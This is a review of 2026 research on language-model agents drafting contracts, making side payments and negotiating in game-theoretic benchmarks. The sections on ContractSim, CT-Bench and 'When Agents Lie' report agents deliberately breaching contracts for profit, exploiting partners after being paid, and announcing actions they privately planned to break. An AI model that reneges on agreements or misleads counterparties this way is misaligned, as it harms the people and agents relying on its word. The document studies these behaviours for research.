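| **Player 1 holds back** | 6 − *g*, 2 + *g* | 4, 4 |

If player 1 invests, player 2 gets 10 by sharing and 20 − *g* by keeping everything, so sharing is better for player 2 only if *g* is more than 10. A gap of 5 would be ample in the other three games but is less than half of what this one requires. An agent that had learned to attach a modest fine to defection, without calculating what the other player stood to gain, would therefore fail in this game even though it succeeded in the other three.

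But a second explanation is more favorable to the models. Suppose *g* is 5. Player 1 should still invest, because that yields 10 instead of 1 if player 2 shares, and 5 instead of 4 if player 2 keeps. Player 2 then keeps everything and pays the 5, for payoffs of (5, 15). The total is 20, the same as if player 2 had shared, and both players do better than the 4 they would get without a contract. The same holds for any *g* between 4 and 10. Such a draft fails the benchmark's test because player 2 does not take the cooperative action, but it does contain a working side payment, since player 2 pays player 1 to invest.

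An agent playing as player 2 and told to maximise its own points should prefer this contract to one with a gap above 10, because it gets 15 points instead of 10 and player 1 still has a reason to sign. So the 50% to 67% may include both shrewd drafting and poor arithmetic. The votes may reflect the same conflict. In most of the other games with contracts or mediators, at least one draft won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time, but contracts in the Trust game were one of two exceptions. Checking whether player 2's drafts had smaller gaps than player 1's would help separate the two explanations.

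### When the prompt announces a payment

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested payments more loosely. They had GPT-5.1 write 1,535 stories based on a catalogue of AI risks. Each story has the structure of one of six two-player games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma story, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. A model reads the story from each side in turn and recommends an action. An outcome counts as optimal if it gives the highest total payoff.

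Fifteen models reached the optimal outcome in 61% of the stories and in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. They seem far more cooperative than *CoopEval*'s models were without a mechanism, but much of the difference comes from the stories. When Cobben and colleagues showed only the payoffs, without a story, models chose mutual defection in about 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Cobben and colleagues then tested six models on versions of the stories with a few added sentences representing different institutions. In the payment version, each side learns that the other has offered it a substantial transfer for choosing its part in a good joint outcome, "making this option more profitable for you than any alternative". Of three further versions, one words the offer formally, one stresses that the payer has always kept such promises, and one presents the money as fair recognition.

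The six models reached the optimal outcome 62% of the time before any of the five institutions was added. Each institution raised this rate, with the smallest gain (3 percentage points) from a contract that binds the other side and the largest (31 points) from a mediator's recommendation. The first version of *GT-HarmBench* had 2,009 scenarios. *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a summary of that version, reports that side payments, penalties and mediators improved outcomes by 14 to 18 points.

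These gains are weak evidence that the models understand payments. The payment prompt names the action to take and states that the payment is large enough without giving an amount, so the model has nothing to work out. The prompt also doesn't mention that the model's own side will have to pay. The mediator prompt had the largest effect, even though it only recommends the action and leaves the payoffs unchanged. Some of the payment prompt's effect may therefore also come from naming an action.

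Still, the models responded to incentives at least some of the time, rather than agreeing to whatever sounded cooperative. In the prompt that gained only 3 points, a model learns that the other party has bound itself to cooperate, which is no reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, the best reply to a driver who will swerve is to go straight. When each side learned from the same prompt that the other would swerve, crashes rose from 6% to 38%. A cleaner test of payments would vary the amount and include offers too small to be worth accepting, which a model that understood payments would turn down.

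Cobben and colleagues also measured "Nash accuracy", the share of outcomes that are Nash equilibria. Payments lowered it by 5 percentage points from a baseline of 44%. The researchers suggest that payments may encourage cooperative departures from equilibrium, but they score the outcomes using the original story's payoffs, which leave out the payment.

Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma from *CoopEval* will receive 2 points from the other for cooperating. The payoffs are then the same as under the contract with *t* = 2 above, so cooperation is dominant and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Scoring on the original payoffs, however, would still treat mutual defection as correct and mark down a model that responds correctly to the payment by cooperating.

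In other games the same correct response raises the score. The best outcome in a Stag Hunt is an equilibrium even without payments, so when a payment leads both players to it, a result that would have counted as a miss counts as a hit. The overall fall of 5 points combines these opposite effects, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the models reasoned well.

### Familiar games in which nobody loses

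Neither experiment shows whether an agent would think of paying unprompted, because *CoopEval* asks agents for a contract and *GT-HarmBench* presents them with an existing offer. Defection in *CoopEval*'s games without a mechanism isn't evidence either way, because agents had no way to make an offer in those games.

The games are also famous. Despite the neutral labels, Gemini 3 Flash wrote "This is a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" in a reasoning trace printed by Tewolde and colleagues. They found that models did best in this game, and suspect this may be because it is simple or appears often in the training data. Some models also recognize games described as stories. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to name the game behind a scenario, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were right more than 95% of the time. A model trained on many textbook discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma may recall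 that fining defectors solves it. That knowledge would still be useful, but it might not carry over to a situation that no textbook covers.

*CoopEval* also leaves out compensation almost entirely. In all four of its dilemmas, every player does better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, so full cooperation leaves no losers to compensate. Agents also could not draft a contract under which one player pays another after both have cooperated, because the same numbers apply to all players and the payments always cancel when everyone takes the same action. Most of the agents wrote penalty clauses.

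To arrange compensation, the drafter of a contract must work out who would lose from a plan and how much, then make sure that party receives at least that amount when the plan succeeds. The models' trouble with the Trust game is one sign that unequal roles make contracts harder to write. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which introduces a separate set of tests, also reports that agents perform poorly in asymmetric settings.

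## Can an agent buy the help it needs, and are the promises kept?

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, by Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, tests language models by having them play both sides of CT-Bench, a version of the board game Colored Trails, which researchers have used since 2004 to study bargaining. In half of the games, one player can finish alone and the other cannot. The stronger player would lose something by helping, so the weaker player has to buy the help. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reviews experiments in which programs played Colored Trails with people, including one in which nobody enforced the agreements.

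### A player who needs one chip

Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom right. Moving onto a square uses up one chip of that square's colour. The start and the goal are green, and of the other fourteen squares, seven are red and seven are blue. Red begins with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue with 14 blue and 2 green. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, whatever its colour, and a player who doesn't scores nothing.

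There are 80 boards of three types:

- On 20 independent boards, both players can finish with their own chips.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, neither can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

Suppose that on an asymmetric board Blue is one red chip short, and Red can complete a shortest route, which takes six moves, with its own chips. Without a trade, Red finishes with 10 of its 16 chips and scores 70, while Blue scores 0. If Red gives Blue a red chip, Red finishes with 9 chips and scores 65, while Blue uses 6 of its 17 chips and scores 75. The total doubles from 70 to 140, but Red is 5 points worse off.

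Red therefore needs more than 5 points in compensation, and Blue can offer any amount below 75. A payment of 10 gives Red 75 and Blue 65, so both do better than they could alone. Leftover chips are worth points, so the players can also pay with chips. If Blue gives two blue chips for the red one, the scores are again 75 and 65.

Whether Red needs a payment to gain from a trade depends on the assumption about Red's route. If Red's own chips only allowed a detour of eight moves, Red would score 60 alone. Swapping one red chip for one blue might then let both players take six moves and score 70 each, so Red would gain without any additional payment.

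Wyse and colleagues told every agent that it was selfish and should cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. They also told both agents the best route for each player and the chips that route required. The agents therefore had to work out what help was worth, but not who needed it.

### Trades, promises and contracts

In one mode of the game, players swap chips immediately. In the other, called Pay-for-Partner, they can't hand over chips in advance. Instead, a player promises to cover a certain number of the other's moves, and decides whether to honour the promise when the other player reaches the square. The player who made the promise may refuse or may have run out of the right chips.

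Wyse and colleagues also let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move, with up to eight messages. They tried three kinds:

- A tile contract lists squares and says who will pay for whom. The program transfers the chips automatically, and a player who has promised a chip it cannot supply scores zero.
- A plain-language tile contract covers the same ground, but the conversation itself is the contract. Another model reads it each turn and decides whether it covers the move.
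- A points contract lets each player promise the other up to 20 points, due if the player who made the promise reaches the goal. The program moves the points at the end.

Of the three, the points contract is most clearly a side payment. It enforces the payment but not the help, so Blue still has to get its chip from Red after both sign.

Six models played the games, nearly always against copies of themselves, and the table shows averages over the models. The joint score covers all 80 boards and is a share of the highest possible total. The "both gain" columns show the share of asymmetric boards on which both players beat their solo scores.

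| | Pay-for-Partner: joint score | Pay-for-Partner: both gain | Direct trading: joint score | Direct trading: both gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0.77 | 0% | 0.81 | 20% |
| **Tile contract** | 0.89 | 6% | 0.84 | 17% |
| **Plain-language tile contract** | 0.75 | 9% | 0.73 | 13% |
| **Points contract** | 0.78 | 10% | 0.82 | 26% |

No model left both players better off on any asymmetric board when it had only promises to rely on. The models could sometimes find such deals, though, since they did so on a fifth of the boards when they could trade chips directly.

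Direct trading is easier because both sides hand over their chips at once, so neither has to trust the other, and because Blue can add an extra chip to its offer. Under Pay-for-Partner, Blue can only compensate Red by covering Red's moves, and a route of red squares leaves Blue nothing to cover except the green goal. For Blue to cover more, Red would have to switch to an equally short route across some blue squares. An agent has to plan the route and the compensation together to see this, and the prompt already lists a different route as Red's best.

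The same difficulty probably explains who gained from tile contracts. Blue's average score on asymmetric boards rose by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. In 49% of the tile contracts on these boards, each player covered the same number of squares. If Red already has a shortest route, covering one square for Blue and having Blue cover one in return leaves Red with 70 points, the same as it would get alone. Wyse and colleagues also suspect that the models default to balanced terms because they fail to see what a new route would make possible.

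Plain-language contracts did worst for a different reason. On mutually dependent boards under Pay-for-Partner, both players finished 46% of the time with a plain-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with an ordinary tile contract. The plain-language contracts usually covered slightly less than the agents needed, and the agents then turned down further trades on the grounds that they already had a contract. The model that interpreted the contracts made only 3 mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, so its errors don't explain the result.

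### When a one-way payment is the right one

On asymmetric boards, only one player stood to receive anything in 39% of points contracts, rising to 74% for the two Qwen models. Wyse and colleagues label these contracts "Winner Takes All" and conclude that points contracts permit highly unequal outcomes. The arithmetic suggests a more favorable interpretation if Blue is the one who pays.

In one of their sample negotiations, between two copies of GPT-4.1, Blue needed a single red chip. Red asked for 20 points, Blue offered 5, and Red came down to 18. Blue then offered 15 but said it would accept 18, so Red stayed at 18 and got it. Blue bargained badly, but Red was right to refuse 5, which would only have made up for the chip it gave away. If both players carry out the deal and Red has a shortest route, Red scores 83 points and Blue 57, which are gains of 13 and 57 over no deal.

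Blue would thus get about four fifths of the surplus from a contract that looks as unequal as possible. CT-Bench measures inequality in scores on a scale from 0 to 0.5, and the contract would reduce it from 0.5 (scores of 70 and 0) to 0.09 (83 and 57). Because of the 20-point cap, Red could get at most 15 of the 70 points of surplus on such a board. A balanced contract in which each player pays the other 10 points for finishing would be worse for Red, because the payments cancel and Red ends up with 65.

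If Red pays Blue instead, a one-way contract is a mistake on Red's part. Wyse and colleagues don't break down the 39% by direction, but they report that GPT-4.1 playing Red secured on average 12.9 points more than it promised when each side could see the other's position, and 5.1 more when neither could. So that model, at least, seems to have got the direction right and to have charged more when it knew how badly Blue needed help.

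Yet GPT-4.1 rarely benefited from these contracts. Its pairs signed every points contract, but on asymmetric boards, both players beat their solo scores 0% of the time under Pay-for-Partner and only 7% of the time with direct trading. Both players finished on 46% of all boards under Pay-for-Partner, but half of all boards are of the other two types, so Blue must almost never have finished on an asymmetric one. The agents agreed on a price for help and then failed to exchange it, even though Red would have earned more by helping.

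Other agents got the price wrong. In another example from the paper, an agent that could finish alone offered to pay its partner 2 points if it succeeded itself, and asked for 5 if its partner succeeded. The net payment of 3 was less than the value of one chip, so the agent would lose by helping unless it also got something for the chip. The agent said the terms reflected the greater risk it was taking.

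### Who honours a promise to pay for a move

Across all boards without contracts, players failed to keep 32% of the Pay-for-Partner promises that came due. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, with Llama Maverick at 13%, GPT-4.1 at 23%, Qwen-3-235B at 39% and Llama Scout at 53%. These figures include promises that a player could no longer keep because it had run out of chips, so they measure unreliability more than dishonesty.

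Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the mutually dependent boards. Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1 broke 28 of its 109 promises to Haiku. Breaking promises did not hurt GPT-4.1, which outscored Haiku by 7 to 9 points. But Qwen-3-30B exploited GPT-4.1. When Qwen moved first, it let GPT-4.1 pay for Qwen's moves, then stopped cooperating once it reached the goal. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. When GPT-4.1 moved first, it scored zero.

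Tile contracts raised GPT-4.1's average against Qwen to between 48 and 54 points, but with points contracts it stayed below 4. An enforceable payment only works if the partner responds to incentives. Tile contracts don't depend on this because the program transfers the chips automatically.

Points contracts did have a modest effect where the temptation to break a promise was strongest. On some boards, one player holds the colour of both squares next to the goal and no longer needs the other player once its own path is clear. The contracts reduced broken promises at those squares from 30% to 21%.

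All six models date from 2025. Each played every board once under each set of rules, except GPT-4.1, which played five times. With direct trading, Llama Maverick left both players better off on 42% of asymmetric boards, the highest rate without a contract. The Llama results need particular caution, however, because both Llama models also made many trades that brought them no benefit. Some of their success may come from a willingness to trade rather than from good pricing.

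### Newer models and a longer contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in ContractSim, a test suite where a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract for pizza, pasta and soup in plain language. They then carry it out over eleven weeks, alternating six payments with five deliveries, though nothing forces either side to keep to the terms.

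The difficulty comes from uncertainty. In the hardest versions, ingredient prices change from week to week, stock spoils, and a caterer who orders six units of an ingredient may receive as few as three but pays for all six. Only the caterer knows these odds. In one such version, a good deal exists but leaves little room for error. By a rough calculation, the ingredients for a pizza that the customer values at $12 cost about $8 on average, including lost deliveries. A soup costs slightly more to make than the $3 it is worth to the customer, who still needs at least one every week.

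Sajja and colleagues judge a contract by calculating what each side could expect if both behaved as "rational conditional compliers". Such a party earns as much as it can within the terms, and stops complying once it sees the other side break them. A bad result therefore means the terms were bad, not that either side cheated.

The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In the four easier versions of the game, all nine pairings of the three models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the two hardest versions, seven pairings did so in one and only three in the other. The agents' problem was that they signed contracts they should have refused. About 15% of all contracts left at least one side worse off than if it had walked away.

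A simple program that starts with a high demand and gradually lowers it found mutually beneficial contracts even in the hardest version, using only what its own side knew. Private information therefore can't fully explain the models' shortcomings. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because Sajja and colleagues plot its best agreements from many runs with different settings but report the average of three negotiations for each pairing of models.

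The models also rarely included clauses that could have helped when a delivery fell short, unless the prompt told them to consider it. Such a clause can let the caterer make up a missed delivery later or substitute other dishes, or let the customer deduct the value of missing dishes from the next payment. The deduction is compensation that the parties agree on before they know whether it will be needed. When prompted, the models added these clauses, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil.

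### Breaking a contract on purpose

Sajja and colleagues tested separately whether models keep their contracts. They gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and paired each model with programs that cooperated for as long as the model did. The table shows the share of games in which the model broke the contract first.

| | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 27% | 42% |
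| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 44% | 16% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 90% | 29% |

As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once the caterer had delivered everything. It met its obligations in about five weeks out of six, so the 90% mostly reflects one missed payment per contract. This was profitable, as it ended with an average of $366 in cash and food, compared with $344 for a program that kept its promises.

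Most of the customers' breaches were deliberate. Claude Opus 5.5 read the models' reasoning and classified 94% of these breaches as deliberate underperformance for profit, although 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches had no usable reasoning to classify. Suppliers have more ways to fail by accident. Among suppliers, 89% of Claude's breaches were deliberate, but about two thirds of Gemini's were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients. Models breached contracts that were easier to fulfil at least as often as harder ones.

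Each model had instructions to maximise its own profit or utility, and no one could punish a customer for skipping the last payment. A perfectly selfish player would skip it too. The breaches are therefore evidence of what the models will do under such instructions, but they provide little evidence about whether the models understood their obligations.

Two changes to the instructions cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Sajja and colleagues told some agents to avoid "unilaterally violating the contract", and told others that they were in a repeated game and might lose future business with the same partner. When agents received both messages, customers earned little more than the honest program, and suppliers earned substantially less. Advising agents to plan ahead had no significant effect.

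The wording of the story also mattered, at least for Claude. When Sajja and colleagues changed the contract from catering to hosting AI models, keeping the rules the same and multiplying every sum by a thousand, the rate at which Claude was the first to break a contract rose from 32% to 57%, averaged over both roles and three kinds of partner. An agent that behaves well in one setting may not in another with the same incentives.

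### Announcements that bind nobody

Two related studies report even higher rates of broken promises, but the promises were of a weaker kind. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models which actions it and the other players had announced, then let it choose what to do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the experimenters had assigned these promises, and a model might reasonably give little weight to a promise it did not make itself.

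In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed that problem. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Agents broke from 0% of their announcements (Claude in one game) to 98.6% (Llama in another), and the rate varied widely between games for all three models. In the games where agents broke the most announcements, they had usually described the deviation in their private plans.

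Even so, agents sometimes broke their announcements by cooperating more than they had said they would. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents kept announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98% of their announcements but did better than GPT-5.2 agents, which broke nearly as many and all ordered the expensive meal. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of this game and only 6% in the second, after seeing the results.

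Mixed groups also had unequal payoffs because some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as talk. The differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. None of these announcements was made in exchange for anything, whereas someone who helps in return for a promised payment gives something up in reliance on the promise. The evidence from CT-Bench and ContractSim is therefore more relevant to side payments.

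### What an expected breach does to a payment

Suppose Blue, still one red chip short, promises Red 10 points for the chip, but nothing enforces the promise. Red loses 5 points for certain by giving up the chip. If Red thinks Blue will keep the promise with probability *q*, it expects to receive 10*q* points, so it should help only if *q* is more than one half. For a promise of *p* points, *q* must be more than 5/*p*.

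A player known to keep one promise in ten would therefore have to offer more than 50 points for a chip worth 5. Even that might not work, because a larger promise is more tempting to break. If Red is certain that Blue will break its promise, no offer is high enough. Blue then loses the 65 points it could have had by being trustworthy, while breaking the promise would have saved it only 10.

Sajja and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that keeping a contract can be the selfish choice. They assume that the agent can commit to a plan and that its partner knows the plan before signing. The partner signs only if the agent plans to comply, and both are better off with the deal than without it. The partner might know the plan from the agent's past conduct, or because one AI agent can simulate another.

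The argument applies only to breaches that would leave the partner worse off than having no deal. If Blue planned to pay 6 of the promised 10 points, Red would still gain 1 point and should still help. When GPT-5.6 Sol skips the last payment, as it tends to do, the partner may often still be better off than with no deal. A supplier who expected this might sign anyway and ask for more money earlier.

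Repeated dealings can also deter small breaches. Suppose Red will never help Blue again after one broken promise. Blue gets 65 points each time it pays, or 75 once and nothing afterwards if it doesn't. By the formula in Sajja and colleagues' proof, Blue does better by paying if the chance of another such deal is at least 10/75, or about 13%. GPT-5.6 Sol's average results as a customer give almost the same threshold. It gained about $22 by breaking contracts, but would lose about $144 per contract if a supplier refused to deal with it again. So even a modest chance of further business should have been enough to make it pay in full.

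## Do models trade concessions across issues?

The customers and caterers in ContractSim bargained over several terms at once, so they could also have gained by logrolling. Logrolling requires agents to find out which issues each side cares about most and to ask for something in return for each concession.

### Three books, a hat and two balls

In an example from *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), two agents divide 3 books, 1 hat and 2 balls, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first agent values each book and each ball at 2 points and the hat at 0. The second values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at 0. Neither knows the other's values at the start.

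A naive approach would be to split each type of item as evenly as possible and toss a coin for the odd book and the hat. Each agent gets a ball, worth 2. The first also gets one and a half books on average, worth 3, and the second gets the hat half the time, which is also worth 3 on average. Trading the hat for the books does much better:

| | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
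| **Even split with coin tosses (average)** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Books for the hat, one ball each** | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| **Books for the hat, both balls to the first agent** | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| **Books for the hat, both balls to the second agent** | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The last three rows are the only Pareto-optimal divisions. In any other division, the second agent holds a book or the first agent holds a hat. That item is worth nothing to the agent holding it, so handing it over would help one agent without hurting the other. The balls are worth the same to both agents, so they affect only how the agents split the 16 points.

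This is an easy case because each agent gives up something worthless to it. Usually an agent gives up something it values, so it has to check that what it gets in return is worth more to it.

Jiang and colleagues gave this problem to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, playing against a copy of itself. The first agent proposed the trade, offering to give up the hat in return for the books and balls. Its partner replied with the trade the wrong way round, asking for the three books and offering the hat and both balls. The agents then repeatedly went over their score calculations and had no deal after 11 turns.

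Jiang and colleagues trained the negotiator over four rounds. In each round, it held 400 conversations with a fixed copy of the original model. The researchers used these conversations to fit a second model that predicted how well the negotiation would turn out after a given reply, then trained the negotiator to write replies with better predicted outcomes. They did not tell the negotiator to trade concessions, and the reward counted only its own points and shrank by 10% with each turn.

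After training, the agent asked what its partner wanted, proposed keeping the books and one ball, and reached a deal worth 8 points to each side in four turns. Jiang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 compare 300 pairs of conversations from before and after training to see whether the agent's behavior had changed more generally.

| Share of conversations in which the agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
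| **traded across types of item** | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| **used what its partner had said** | 82.7% | 91.3% |
| **revealed what items were worth to it** | 71.3% | 57.0% |
| **claimed every item of its most valuable type** | 49.0% | 61.3% |

The agreement rate rose from 81% to 87%. On new scenarios, the average score rose from 0.52 to 0.70, where 1 means 5 points without delay. Part of the increase in score came from finishing sooner, but the deals also became more valuable to the trained agent.

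The untrained model already traded across items in most conversations, so learning to trade can explain only part of the improvement. The trained agent also learned to reveal less about its own values and make more use of its partner's. This works well against a partner that discusses its values freely, but two agents trained this way might struggle to find a trade. Because the reward ignored the partner's points, the trained agent may also have raised its score partly by taking a larger share of the surplus without increasing the total.

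In a second task, a job offer with five issues, concessions aimed at what the worker valued appeared in 52% of conversations before training and 80% afterwards. In one such conversation, the recruiter offered the worker's preferred company, workplace and position from the start. When the worker objected to the salary, the recruiter raised it from 30 to 45 and left the other terms unchanged, including the weekly holiday, which was below what the worker wanted.

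### What the early benchmarks could measure

Models did poorly in older tests of logrolling, though some of those tests gave them little chance to do well. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had models negotiate over one or two issues and found that they struggled most with cooperative bargaining.

In the two-issue games where the sides had different priorities, meeting in the middle on both issues would give each side 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When two copies of a model reached agreement, they averaged between 0.45 and 0.56, so they gained almost nothing from their different priorities. GPT-4 averaged 0.52 and agreed in only 5% of games, which may mean a single game, since it played each type only about 15 times. When there was one issue and both sides wanted the same outcome on it, GPT-4's agreements averaged 0.99, so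 it could find a shared interest even though it apparently could not find a profitable trade between issues.

NegotiationArena, a platform that Bianchi, Chia and colleagues introduced in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), includes a resource exchange game. One player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other starts with 5 of X and 25 of Y, and each tries to maximise its total resources. Every unit counts the same and the total is fixed at 60, so one player can gain only at the other's expense. GPT-4 sometimes offered 10 X for 3 Y, with the explanation that this would "diversify my portfolio". The game doesn't reward variety, so the trade would leave GPT-4 with 7 fewer units.

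*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) later used the same game, with the same limitation, as its cooperative setting and took a larger volume of trade as a sign of richer exploration. Agents exchanged about 16 units per game in English and nearly 19 in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati. But the game fixes the two sides' combined payoff, so their average payoffs added up to 60 in every language, and the extra trading did not increase the total.

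Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, built a more ambitious test from an exercise for teaching negotiation. Six parties negotiate over five issues in a building project, with 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and a second party with a veto. With the best prompt, GPT-4 agents found a passing deal in 81% of games. Without the instruction to infer what the other parties wanted, the rate fell to 60%.

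The drop suggests that thinking about other people's priorities helps, but it isn't clear that negotiating does. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) added a baseline in which the proposer names a final deal without talking to anyone. With GPT-4o mini, six negotiating agents succeeded in 80% of games and the lone proposer in 90%. With only ten games of each kind, the difference means little, but negotiation clearly wasn't necessary for success.

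García and colleagues explain this by noting that the public description of the game reveals most of the parties' preferences. Anyone can guess, for example, that a party called the Environmental League opposes permanent ecological damage. The other parties also never decide anything, because the program votes on their behalf whenever a deal meets their minimum.

The score has another weakness as a measure of logrolling. Of the 77 passing deals in the main game, 62 were on the Pareto frontier, so once the agents had found a passing deal, they could seldom improve it for one party without hurting another. The parties' average score still ranged from 51.5 to 69.8 across the passing deals. If the parties could have paid one another in points, they could have moved to a deal with a higher total and compensated anyone who lost, but the game doesn't allow transfers.

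### Ten terms of a car sale

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how agents use information about each other. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. In each trial, the researchers drew random weights for both agents and gave each agent a list of which terms were critical, important or flexible for it. In some conditions, one or both agents also saw a similar list for the other side.

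All the agents had instructions to logroll by conceding on flexible terms to win on critical ones, so they didn't have to come up with the strategy themselves. Informed agents also had instructions to demand something in return for anything the other side valued.

The main experiment ran 100 trials per condition with Qwen3-235B. In the table, 0 is the value of the worst contract an agent could sign, which is also its fallback payoff, and 1 is the value of its ideal contract.

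| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| **Buyer only** | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| **Seller only** | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| **Both** | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044, even though one would expect a well-informed seller to do better. The buyer's gain is too large to attribute to chance, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. These results suggest that telling sellers what buyers wanted helped the buyers but not the sellers.

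The informed agents had noticed the information they were given. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning, and counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's top five priorities and got the direction right. Informed agents passed roughly 0.7 accuracy by the middle of the negotiation. Before making any offer, one informed buyer had correctly noted that the seller wanted a high price, preferred to sell a sedan and liked annual servicing. The buyer had been given a list of these preferences, so this is evidence that it paid attention rather than that it could work out what someone wants. Uninformed agents did worse but still beat chance, so they must have learned something from the conversation.

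#### Concessions without a return

Cosentino and colleagues then compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. For turns on which an agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, they checked whether the new offer also improved the terms that mattered most to that agent. On average, the agent's own gain on these turns was close to zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least back for its concessions.

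This test is strict enough to miss some real trades. Suppose a seller opens at $50,000 with a standard interior, and later offers a luxury interior if the buyer will accept that price. This is logrolling, but the seller's gain counts as zero because its asking price hasn't changed. An agent that opens by asking for everything it wants can only concede after that, so the measure never records a gain for it. The measure also misses a concession that the other side returns on the next turn.

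The finished contracts are more convincing evidence that sellers didn't trade concessions on features for a higher price. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or servicing, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. The average final price when the seller gave way on the model or interior was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave way. Price made up only 17% of what mattered to buyers, while these features made up more than half, so sellers could have asked for a higher price in return and buyers could have afforded it.

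The first price that either side mentioned predicted the final price. How much the buyer and seller cared about price made little difference to it.

#### Better deals for somebody

Cosentino and colleagues judge the agents mainly by whether information helps the side that has it. The agents failed by that standard, because the side that knew more did not reliably profit. But logrolling can also increase the total value of a deal, and the agents did use what they knew to find better deals. When both sides were informed, the average distance between their deal and the Pareto frontier fell by about a third, from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek.

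To teach agents to trade concessions, Cosentino and colleagues also had each agent fill in a template before every offer, naming something to concede, something to demand in return and a package combining the two. The template made no clear difference to efficiency. With both sides informed, Qwen's distance from the frontier was 0.058 with the template and 0.053 without it, while DeepSeek's was 0.066 with it and 0.074 without it.

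One exchange from the experiment suggests why. The buyer offered to accept a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered to include accessories but cut the trade-in allowance back to $5,000. Each offer was sensible on its own, but the seller's removed what the buyer had wanted in return for the down payment. Agents that propose a new trade every turn may never build on one another's proposals.

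Qwen agents also failed to reach a deal more often with the template (20% of trials) than without it (13%). Neither this difference nor the 22% in the table above deserves much weight, because the rate also varied between runs of the same condition. Cosentino and colleagues ran the condition with no information and no template twice, once for each experiment, and 13% of trials ended without a deal the first time and 5% the second.

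### How similar totals can hide different bargaining

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people and with purpose-built programs. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. Most colours had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip, but a green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, so players could use green chips as money. This puts the game somewhere between logrolling and buying. The players took turns proposing swaps, nine in all, and either of the other two could accept. The 216 human participants received a bonus based on what they gained by trading.

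Qian and colleagues then calculated the largest total gain each group could have made without leaving any player worse off. This upper bound assumes a planner who knows everyone's values, so players with private information could not expect to reach it.

In the version with three colours, groups of people reached 59% of the upper bound and groups of GPT-4o agents reached 62%. Across all versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42% to 45%. The purpose-built Bayesian agents did best, with 74% to 80%. They start with a probability for each value another player might have and revise it whenever that player accepts or rejects an offer.

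GPT-4o and human traders reached similar totals but bargained quite differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o tended to offer more than it asked for, sometimes as many as five chips for one, and it proposed trades that would leave it worse off more often than people did. Other GPT-4o agents usually accepted its offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and other players often turned them down.

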